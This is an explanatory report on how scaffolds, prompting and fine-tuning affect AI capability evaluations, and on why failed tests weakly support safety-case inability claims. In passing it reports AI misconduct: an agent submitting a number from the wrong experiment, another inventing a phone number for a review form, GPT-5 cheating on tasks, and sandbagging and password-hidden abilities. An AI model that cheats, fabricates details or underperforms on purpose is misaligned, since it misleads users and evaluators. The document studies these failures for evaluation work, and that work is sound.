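In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data from a published study and has to reproduce a result. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran three models on a corrected version with 39 tasks. CORE-Agent and OpenCode are open-source scaffolds. The last column is for the model developer's own scaffold, either Codex or Claude Code.

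| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |

GPT-5.4 solved 20 tasks with CORE-Agent and 37 with Codex, a difference far too large to be due to chance. CORE-Agent was the worst scaffold for GPT-5.4 but the best for Opus 4.6, so it isn't simply a bad scaffold. GPT-5.4 used medium reasoning effort with both CORE-Agent and Codex, though reasoning settings differed between some of the runs.

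Decomposition doesn't seem to explain the difference. GPT-5.4 read its answer off an image of a chart in 56% of runs with CORE-Agent and 1% with Codex. This often failed when the model did it after giving up on the original code. In another task, CORE-Agent's file links pointed to the wrong place, which left the input folder empty. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the study's results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 encountered a similar fault, but it repaired the links and solved the task.

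Nadgir and colleagues also varied the number of sub-agents that Codex could run at once, which comes closer to testing the effect of splitting the work. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with no sub-agents, 94.9% with up to one, 97.4% with up to three, 92.3% with up to six and 97.4% with up to nine. One task is worth 2.6 points, so these differences are well within ordinary variation. The score without sub-agents was already so high that adding them could do little to improve it.

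Even scaffolds with identical scores can solve different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks with each of CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the two scaffolds disagreed on 12 tasks. Choosing the best of all three scaffolds for each task after seeing the results (oracle selection) would give 100%. Nadgir and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. But the seven failures with CORE-Agent and the seven with OpenCode had only one task in common, about as expected if the failures were random. Repeated runs with each scaffold would show how many of these disagreements are due to the scaffold.

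SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, has a much larger public record. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 submissions from 2023 to 2025 without running any models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The median range among models with at least two scaffolds was 15.6 points.

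To estimate ordinary variation, they looked at five cases where the same model and scaffold had been submitted more than once. The median range was 5.4 points, about a third as large. This figure is only a rough guide. One scaffold's three submissions solved 198, 277 and 314 problems, probably because its developers had improved it between submissions, so the repeats include more than chance. But nine scaffolds would tend to produce a wider range than two or three repeats even if all the differences were random.

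The submissions also came from different teams, which put in different amounts of effort, so Liu and colleagues don't claim that the scaffolds caused the differences. They did find that some scaffolds swapped places in the ranking when the model changed, so a fixed correction for each scaffold would not give a reliable ranking of models.

The evidence from tau-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated user, is much weaker. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* tests three models with the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points, and GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold but came last under another.

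Each of these scores comes from one attempt at 15 tasks, so 26.7 points is only four tasks. If a model had a 50% chance of solving each task, the best and worst of four such scores would differ by about 27 points on average from chance alone. Real scores vary less than this because a model almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. But the result is still compatible with the scaffold having little or no effect, and none of the differences were statistically significant.

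Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, found that scaffolds had little effect on success in more than 25,000 agent runs on scientific tasks such as identifying a molecule from its spectra. In their statistical model, the language model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

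The comparison covered only two scaffolds, ReAct and a similar loop with a more structured way of calling tools, and neither was designed to split a task into sub-tasks. The three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, differed greatly in ability. The 1.5% is therefore not a general estimate of how much scaffolds matter, since a study with three similar models and two very different scaffolds could easily find that the choice of scaffold mattered more than the choice of model.

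Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents part of an earlier successful run to continue from. On routine tasks, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, one or two successful steps were enough to raise the score. On tasks such as identifying a molecule, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

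## What a failed test shows about what a model can do

Suppose a company tests a model on two hundred tasks that involve breaking into computer networks. The model completes 40% of them, and the company concludes that the model can't help criminals attack a power station. This inability claim goes well beyond what the score shows.

A company can present such a claim in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries also use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one based on an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues worked out a detailed version for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). They wrote that developers at the time relied largely on inability arguments, explicitly or implicitly.

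### The inability argument

In its simplest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. The model scored below the danger threshold under set-up E.
2. E is close to the best set-up that the relevant users could build.
3. Later improvements in elicitation will raise the score by no more than a stated margin.
4. The model therefore lacks the capability for the purpose at hand.

Let s be the score under E, g the number of points that the best set-up within the users' reach would add, m the margin for later improvements and T the threshold. The conclusion follows if

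s + g + m < T

With a threshold of 70% and a score of 40%, the claim holds only if g and m add up to less than 30 points. An evaluator who allows 5 points for better set-ups and 15 for later improvements gets 60%, so the claim seems safe. But for model A, the invented model from the earlier examples, g is 42 points, so the claim is false even though the evaluator measured the 40% correctly.

Setting the threshold also requires evidence. Goemans and colleagues propose measuring how well people of different skill levels do on the same tasks with only internet search to help them. A model becomes a concern if it lets someone with no security training perform like a cybersecurity apprentice. For the tasks, they suggest capture-the-flag exercises, in which contestants must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.

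### Failures with other causes

A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, an agent can be blocked by a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out of a website), exceed a limit on how often it can use a service, or get stuck on a badly designed interface (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026, *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*).

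Other obstacles are harder to notice. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment in which researchers asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence. The models often did worse on this question than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences. The question requires an explicit judgement about grammar, which a model can get wrong even if it nearly always writes grammatically.

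*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to text, and treating its replies to prompts as performance. This makes sense for research on what a model has learned about language, but it is less useful for evaluating a model used as a grammar tutor, which has to put its judgements into words.

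People can also disagree about which demands are incidental. Language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the order of the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. The failure is good evidence that those models couldn't solve shuffled puzzles without tools, but weak evidence that they couldn't reason by analogy.

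The best reply to this kind of objection is to test the other demands separately. *MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) did this with tasks that require an agent to reason about its own situation. In one, the agent had to solve a series of problems but was too slow to finish unless it edited a configuration file to speed itself up. One control contained only the problems, and another told the agent exactly how to edit the file. If an agent passes both controls but fails the full task, it probably failed because it didn't work out that it could change its own settings.

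A model's refusal to write an attack program is not evidence that it can't write one, because the model hasn't tried in any useful sense. On a long-standing analysis discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a person has an ability if they would succeed if they tried.

Some wrong answers are not real attempts at the question. An evaluator can test for this by changing the question. Suppose a model answers "francium" to a question about Tesla. If that was a real attempt, the answer should usually change when the question is about Mozart instead, and stay the same when only the wording changes. If the model answers "francium" to everything, it is doing some task other than answering the question.

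### Whether users could build a better set-up

A model's score can depend heavily on the set-up. In an early example, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. With a simple scaffold that provided a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and allowed 50 messages per problem, the model solved about 33%. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it had solved 62.2%. Someone who had seen only the first result and allowed 10 points for better set-ups would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve half the problems.

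Only some of the 29 points were hidden ability. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scaffolds often used more computation and contained knowledge of the benchmark, for example in separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing tests and retrying. An engineer could reasonably build such a scaffold to fix bugs, but it includes part of a human expert's method.

A small gap between two set-ups can also mislead. Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with strong elicitation. For Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they forecast 55% and 66%. They thought the cybersecurity gap was smaller because far fewer people had worked on it. A low estimate of g may therefore only mean that little work has gone into elicitation.

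Goemans and colleagues suggest that, to meet the most demanding standard, evaluators should keep revising the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) until they see no more failures with incidental causes and further work brings little improvement. Ideally, no known method that would predictably produce a large gain should remain untried.

Diminishing returns from one method don't rule out a large gain from another. *The Elicitation Game* tested this with models whose abilities the researchers had hidden behind a password. In some models, they hid the abilities with a new method that was harder to undo. Prompting recovered the abilities of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity as it runs, did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the abilities hidden with the new method.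 Combining methods seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

An evaluator who only used prompts on that coding task could have worked until the score stopped rising and still missed the ability completely. Deliberately hidden abilities may be unusually hard to find, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary tests miss an ability.

An evaluator can argue that a failed test only needs to show what the relevant users could get the model to do. A few good prompts and a common scaffold may come close to the best an amateur could manage, but the evaluator probably puts in too little effort to show what a government could achieve. Starace notes that METR, for its study of how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others. A government could work on this for years, and Goemans and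 colleagues add that it might have private data on software flaws that would make its fine-tuning more effective. They propose a cautious threshold to allow for a gap that the evaluator can't measure.

### Improvements after the test

Elicitation methods improve after a model's release, and the gains have sometimes been large. Least-to-most prompting, for example, raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 0% to 74%. An evaluator who had tested the model before such prompts existed would have needed a margin of 74 points to allow for that gain.

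Other gains are much smaller. Fronsdal and Lindner found that carefully written instructions improved their agents' performance by 5% to 20%, depending on the task. Past improvements are therefore a poor basis for setting a single margin for every task. Assuming a large margin is probably safest where people have only recently started looking for better methods.

Evaluators can answer this objection by claiming only that the model lacks the capability given today's methods, and promising to repeat the test when better ones appear. This works if the company can still withdraw the model. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers that define it, the company can't take them back, and the original margin has to cover every later improvement in methods. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for such a model needs more foresight.

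Pimpale and colleagues warned that even their strong-elicitation forecast might be too low, because it left out recent progress in using more computation during the test. Evaluators can likewise allow for methods that exist but aren't yet widely used, though they can't reliably estimate the effect of methods nobody has invented.

### From the test to the real task

Even a correct upper limit on a model's test score doesn't establish what the model can do outside the test. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that benchmark results are inferences rather than direct measurements. Anyone who treats a score as evidence of a capability already assumes some theory of what that capability is, even if they never state it.

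Goemans and colleagues recommend testing at least the simplest ways of causing harm. They reason that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous in harder ones. This is plausible when the simple and harder ways depend on the same skills, but tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models, as the dispute about counting letters illustrates. A model could fail at a simple attack because it misreads a screen, yet find a flaw in source code that most people would miss.

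The choice of tasks can also be biased, because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to pick tasks the model does badly on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes circularity in a checklist of ways such an argument can fail. A claim that a model lacks an ability would be circular if the test's designers had built the test on the assumption that AI systems lack that ability. For instance, they might leave out all the tools an attack requires because they assume no model could use them. The model would then be certain to fail, and its failure would seem to confirm the assumption.

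The best defence is to have outside experts choose the tasks and check whether success on them predicts success in realistic conditions. A narrower claim also helps. "This model can't complete these exercises at an apprentice's level with these tools" is much easier to support than "this model can't assist a cyberattack".

### Why success and failure differ

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a successful test as conclusive proof that a system has the capability it displayed. The result is a lower bound, because the system may be able to do far more. A failed test also gives a lower bound. A model that scores 40% can get at least 40% under that set-up, and it may be able to get the other 60% under a different one.

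The difference comes from what "can" means. A model can do a task if it succeeds reliably enough in at least one feasible set-up. An evaluator needs only one such set-up to show that the model can do the task, but has to rule out every feasible set-up to show that it can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar view of human abilities, on which someone can do something if they do it in some possible situation that meets certain conditions. A good tennis player still has the ability to serve when she has no racket. Similarly, a model that fails the Tesla question when it has to answer immediately may be able to answer it when it has room to write.

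According to the encyclopedia, only agents have abilities. People dispute whether a language model is an agent. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this dispute by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions.

A single attempt may not show whether someone has an ability, since a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime by luck and a good golfer can miss an easy putt. One recent account of ability therefore requires success in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations. Luck matters more in some tests of models than in others. If the answer to a question is radon, a model could guess it because there are only 118 elements, but it is very unlikely to guess a long random string in a capture-the-flag exercise.

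How reliable a model must be depends on its use. A surgeon's assistant that is right 2% of the time is useless, but an attack that works 2% of the time may be all a criminal needs, since 100 independent attempts have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If failed attempts take little money or effort and don't alert the victim, and the attacker can tell when one has worked, a very low average score is poor evidence of safety.

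A success is also a result of the whole system being tested. Philosophers distinguish narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal make-up, from wide abilities, which also depend on their surroundings. If a model breaks into a network with a particular scaffold, this proves it has the wide ability to do so with that scaffold. How much the success shows about the model alone depends on what the scaffold contributed.

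### When failure becomes good evidence

Repeating a test measures a model's success rate more precisely, but only for the set-up used. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 3%, because a model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 only about 5% of the time. But even thousands of attempts with a bad prompt won't show how often the model would succeed with a good one.

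Varied tests are more informative. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. If it does, each elicitation method has a 60% chance of revealing it, and the methods work or fail independently. After k methods have failed, the chance that the model has the ability is

0.4ᵏ / (1 + 0.4ᵏ)

This is 29% after one failure and 2.5% after four. At that point, the evaluator has good evidence of inability.

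The methods may all fail for the same reason, though. Suppose that, if the model has the ability, there is a 20% chance that no prompt can bring it out, and otherwise each prompt has a 75% chance of doing so. A single prompt still has a 60% chance of success overall. But after four prompts have failed, the chance that the model has the ability is 17% rather than 2.5%, and further failures can't lower it below 16.7%. A failed attempt at fine-tuning could lower it much further, because fine-tuning doesn't depend on finding the right words.

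These percentages are invented, and evaluators rarely know the real ones. Evaluators can estimate them by hiding a similar ability in another model, as in *The Elicitation Game*, and counting how often each method recovers it. If a method never finds the hidden ability, its failure on the original model is not evidence that the ability is absent.

Failure is also stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability when the evaluator has ruled out other likely explanations. In the study of everyday materials, researchers gave the small models the facts and so ruled out missing knowledge as their main problem. The failures on Fronsdal and Lindner's hardest tasks are weaker evidence. No model passed these tasks, even with ten attempts and the best instructions the researchers had found, but the researchers describe no other form of elicitation for these results.

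According to Millière and Rathkopf, the most direct way to find out whether a model failed for some reason other than a lack of ability is to look inside it. For example, when DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong sum of two atomic numbers, researchers found both numbers in its internal states but not the sum. This is better evidence that the model failed to add them than the wrong answer alone. But it applies only to that set-up, since the same model might add them correctly if it wrote out the steps.

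### Revealing an ability or adding one

If a scaffold turns failure into success, it may have revealed an ability the model already had or supplied something the model lacked. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) formally separates these cases. The information a system receives and the actions available to it determine the set of decision rules it could carry out, but within a limited budget it can carry out only some of them. More reasoning or search lets the system use more of that set, while new evidence, tools or memory can enlarge it.

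Liu proves that if two situations look identical to a system but have opposite correct answers, no amount of reasoning can raise its average accuracy on the pair above 50%. This gives a clear test in simple cases. Suppose a model has to say whether the card in a sealed envelope is red or black. If a scaffold raises its score on many such envelopes well above 50%, the scaffold must have given the model some information about the cards. This is also a rare case in which someone can prove that a model can't do something, rather than infer it from failed tests.

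Real questions are less clear-cut because nobody has a full list of what a model knows. Knowing where the sub-questions came from helps in interpreting a failed test.

When a model writes its own sub-questions, the instruction to do so mainly reveals an ability, because it contains nothing about the particular problem. The model couldn't have answered without the instruction, but a student who needs pen and paper for long division can still do long division. The result doesn't show that the model can answer in one step, which is a different ability.

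A correct answer shows less about a model when an expert writes the sub-questions than when the model writes them itself. Suppose a security specialist asks which program on a server is out of date, what flaw that version has and how someone could use the flaw to get in. If the model answers all three and the attack works, the result shows that it can carry out the steps of an expert's plan, but not that it could have come up with the plan itself.

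This distinction matters less for judging risk if the expert's help is easy to copy. If someone published a general list of questions that worked on thousands of servers, an amateur could use it without understanding it. The list and the model together would be dangerous, even though the expert supplied part of the ability. If the expert has to write new questions for every server, the amateur gains little. An evaluator can test how general the questions are by trying them on servers the expert has never seen.

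The same reasoning applies when a stronger model writes the sub-questions, but the stronger model may also be able to do the whole task. It could put most of the solution into the questions, as one trained decomposer did, and the weaker model's success would then be evidence mainly about the stronger model. What the two models can do together still matters if a user can get sub-questions from the stronger model but not the final answer, for instance because it refuses the complete task. It matters much less if the user could get the final answer from the stronger model alone.

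Stronger models don't always give better help. In the patent study, questions from the smallest model helped more than questions from the largest. An evaluator therefore can't assume that questions from the strongest available model show the most a weaker model could do.

Fine-tuning raises the same problem, because in an ordinary test the training examples might teach the model something new. In *The Elicitation Game*, the researchers knew that the model had the ability before they hid it, so they could count a gain from fine-tuning as recovery. A gain after a handful of examples that contain no relevant facts is better evidence of an existing ability than a gain after thousands of worked solutions.

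### Overestimating a model

Evaluators can also overestimate what a model can do. A hint may contain the answer, or the model may have seen the test questions in training. Kapoor and colleagues point out that developers can train a model on any task precise enough for a benchmark, so a high score may not carry over to messier work.

Some scaffolds produce real successes that no user could repeat. Suppose someone writes a separate prompt for each of the two hundred network tasks after studying that task's solution. The model might then complete 95% of them, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar network would have no such prompt. Using that 95% to estimate risk would be as much a mistake as using the 40% from direct prompting.

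Expensive scaffolds are harder to judge. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form computers can run, at a cost of about $20,000. Most hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company or a criminal gang could. More people will be able to afford the same set-up as AI gets cheaper, so a success at that price can be an early warning.

Kapoor and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind, in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded at a cost of about $1,000, of which $25 was for developing the app. A person had to step in once when the agent forgot where it had stored login details, and the agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form. The experiment is good evidence that an agent could do nearly all of this work, but it can't show how often an agent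 would succeed alone because it covered only one app and needed an intervention.

According to Millière and Rathkopf, researchers tend to question successes more readily than failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the primatologist Frans de Waal's term "anthropodenial" for one form of this error, dismissing an ability because it doesn't appear in a recognisably human way. Companies' financial incentives are more mixed, because successes help them advertise a model and failures help them argue that it is safe to release.

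Sceptics of inability claims can also go too far. If they can always imagine a better set-up, g and m have no upper limit, and even a model that produces random text could never be shown to lack a capability. A useful objection names a method that the relevant users could plausibly obtain and gives some reason to expect it to raise the score above the threshold.

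## How evaluators try to avoid underestimating models

A claim that a model can't do something is much stronger if the evaluator has already tried the obvious ways of helping the model. Prompting it to break up its task is one of the easiest, since this may take only a sentence. Deciding which of the remaining failures to fix is harder, as is recording the work so that other people can judge it.

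### The AI Security Institute's protocol

Researchers at the AI Security Institute found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and often didn't transfer from one model or task to another. They spent two months standardising their own practice and wrote a checklist for elicitation experiments.

The checklist covers choosing a baseline, the score a new method has to beat. It also recommends a pilot study, a small trial before the main experiment. A pilot of ten questions would probably be enough to discover that a scaffold's code can't read the sub-questions a model writes.

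Researchers also have to prevent data leakage, for example by developing a prompt on different questions from those in the final test. But if the two sets contain different kinds of questions, the prompt may not help on the test. A prompt developed on questions about ages and atomic numbers might not improve answers to questions about countries.

The Institute's researchers report methods that failed as well as methods that worked, mainly to avoid repeating each other's work. This also helps readers interpret the successes. Suppose a team tries twenty useless prompts and tests each one separately at the usual 5% significance level. The chance that at least one appears to work is

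1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

A reader who learns only about the successful prompt would have no reason to suspect this.

The rest of the checklist includes fixing egregious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and exhausting the prompting techniques that could improve its performance. The Institute treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms, so evaluators still have to judge when they have exhausted the techniques. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. This shows how much an evaluator could miss, but it can't be converted into points on a particular test.

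### METR's rules for fixing failures

METR (2024) published more detailed guidelines for deciding what to do about each failure. The guidelines require a development set and a test set of tasks. Evaluators can use the development set to improve the prompts, tools and scaffold, and to fine-tune the model. They then run the model on the test set to get the final score. The aim is to estimate what a moderate amount of further work could achieve without doing all of it.

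The evaluators start with the best scaffold and tools available. These must at least let the model write a chain of thought, use a command line, and manage tasks too long for its context window. The evaluators then sort the remaining failures into three types.

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun or continue the task, or count the run as a success |
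| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the development set |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Either fix it as if it were spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and count what remains as failures |

METR counts a refusal as a success because a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove the refusal. But the model might still have failed if it had tried, and METR acknowledges that treating real failures as spurious can make the estimate too high.

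The guidelines don't cover self-posed sub-questions, but their definitions also apply when a model fails because it didn't break up its task. The failure is spurious if one general instruction to break up tasks would help on nearly every kind of task, and a tradeoff if that instruction would help on some tasks and hurt on others. It is probably a tradeoff, since splitting the work raised GPT-5.2's chess score but lowered its maths score. Evaluators may not fix the failure in the final test with sub-questions that a person wrote for one particular task, because METR classes a failure due to a lack of task-specific hints as real.

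Before evaluators stop work on the development set, they must fix or work around every spurious failure. They must also deal with either all the major types of failure or, if new causes keep appearing, the five most important ones. This gives them a definite stopping point, although the number five is arbitrary.

METR also lists warning signs. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests the evaluators have fitted the scaffold to particular tasks. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation. If the total score falls after evaluators exclude or rerun some attempts, they may be trying to make the model look weak. As a further check, evaluators can apply the whole procedure to a well-understood model, or to one trained to show its full abilities only when given a password.

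At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the score. A second team can test this claim by trying to raise the score. Outsiders can also read the records of the failed runs and check whether the evaluators classified them correctly.

METR described these recommendations as "reasoned guesses". At the time, it had not run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as expected. The boundary between spurious and real failures is therefore uncertain, and the final score can depend heavily on where evaluators draw it.

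### Scaffolds in METR's time-horizon tests

METR's best-known measurements are of time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long it takes the model. METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

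METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, explains how METR chooses a scaffold for each model. The evaluators try the model on a small development set, pick a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set. They check whether the model had enough tokens, and people review any runs in which it may have cheated. Different models' scores can come from different scaffolds because METR wants to know what each model can do.

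Two of METR's usual scaffolds are ReAct, the simple loop from the GAIA comparison, and Triframe. Before each action, Triframe makes one call to the model to suggest a strategy, several to propose actions, and more to rate the proposals. It then carries out the highest-rated action.

Many people suspected that these general scaffolds led evaluators to underestimate models, because AI companies had put far more work into their own coding agents. METR (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code can start separate agents to plan or search through code, and the prompts for both products encourage to-do lists on long tasks.

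Neither Claude Code nor Codex was significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%. METR also raised the token limit for Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million in case it might need more, but the preliminary estimate of the time horizon barely changed.

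Planning sometimes hindered the model. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan and found only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good. It submitted the solution anyway instead of going back. METR suggests that the model may be strongly inclined to tick items off a list and averse to unticking them.

These results seem to conflict with those of Nadgir and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.4 solved 37 of 39 tasks with Codex and only 20 with another scaffold. But the two studies used different models and tasks, and METR compared the companies' products with scaffolds that already worked well. METR also looked for technical faults before accepting the scores, such as marking code that rejected correct answers in some runs because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR's results suggest that one good scaffold may be about as good as another, but a bad scaffold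 could still lower scores.

Even the software used to run the tests can affect a score. When METR (2026) moved its tests from its own system, Vivaria, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks with both. GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher success rates with Vivaria. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes with Vivaria and 6.0 with Inspect, and o3's was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. On a newer set of tasks, the differences nearly disappeared, and o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

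A test can also underestimate a model if its tasks are too easy. Once a model solves almost all of them, better elicitation can barely raise its score. METR's January 2026 revision increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of them. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

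### Rules and company frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, contains unusually specific rules on elicitation for models that the EU considers capable of causing systemic risk. Companies that sign the code promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation" when they evaluate such a model. They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

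The code lists scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra computation during the test as ways to avoid underestimating a model. At a minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it. If a company plans to sell a model with a scaffold that splits up tasks, testing it only with direct prompting would therefore not be enough.

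Companies don't have to sign the code, but they must comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they can choose another way to show that they comply. The legal duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later.

The code's elicitation rules set no numerical margin for improvements made after the test. A fixed margin would be easier to enforce, but no single margin suits every task. METR's guidelines also leave evaluators to calculate a margin and declare it sufficient. This flexibility makes it hard to prove that a company has done too little, because "state of the art" changes as methods improve.

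An international network of governments that includes the United States has a guide on automated evaluation, which lets evaluators fit prompts to each model when they want to find out what it can do. The guide is advisory. The US standards agency, NIST, has also released evaluation programmes and reports, as Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval*, their proposed protocol for planning and reporting AI evaluations.

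Several leading companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and what the company will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how the industry carries out the tests behind these frameworks, but imposes no requirements. According to the document, good practice includes varying the prompts, running tests several times, and checking whether a low score comes from refusals or sandbagging.

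Companies often compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, they infer that it is safe too. The Forum recommends using techniques such as chain of thought consistently across the models, which makes the comparison fairer but can hide a difference in how the models respond to elicitation.

Suppose that in the invented example at the start, model B is the older model and model A is the new one. With direct prompting, A scores 40% and B scores 55%, so A appears safer. When both use the same sub-question scaffold, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. Each comparison tests both models the same way, but only the one with the scaffold shows that A needs further testing. A company that relies on this method should therefore compare the models under more than one set-up.

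### What outsiders can check

A developer usually publishes a system card with a new model, describing the tests it ran and their results. Outside readers can repeat a public benchmark on the released model, but they usually can't tell how many prompts the developer tried or which results it left out. Carro and colleagues looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers and found very little about why the developers chose particular benchmarks, whether they ran others, or whether the test questions overlapped with the training data.

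Repeating a test after release may not reveal a model's full abilities either. Safeguards in the public version can block answers, and usage limits can prevent outsiders from running enough tests. Evaluators with access before release can do more, but they often get little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations.

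The type of access matters as well as the time. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the replies, sometimes along with the chain of thought, which is enough to try sub-questions. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune it. In *The Elicitation Game*, some of the hidden abilities were recovered only by fine-tuning.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to terms in the EU code. Black-box access with minimal information would count as "best practice", and limited access to the model's internals with substantial information would count as the "state of the art". White-box access would be a "more innovative" option, suitable when a model is much more capable than earlier ones or when a decision to release it depends on the tests. Giving outsiders more access takes up staff time and could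 expose company secrets, though Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries would make these risks manageable.

Information from the developer can partly make up for an evaluator's limited access to a model. Before releasing GPT-5, OpenAI answered an assurance checklist from METR. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. METR also used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose.

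The public may still be unable to see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators a high level of access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence, showing which it could discuss and which it could not, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

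### What published papers leave out

Academic researchers usually have fewer trade secrets to protect, but their papers often omit basic details too. The September 2026 version of the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor covers 18,574 papers and other records that evaluated language models, narrowed down from an initial 112,303 search results. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the researchers had tested the model. The test date matters because a company can change a product without changing its name.

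The audit also compared each paper's best model with the most capable one available at the time of the test. It used the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

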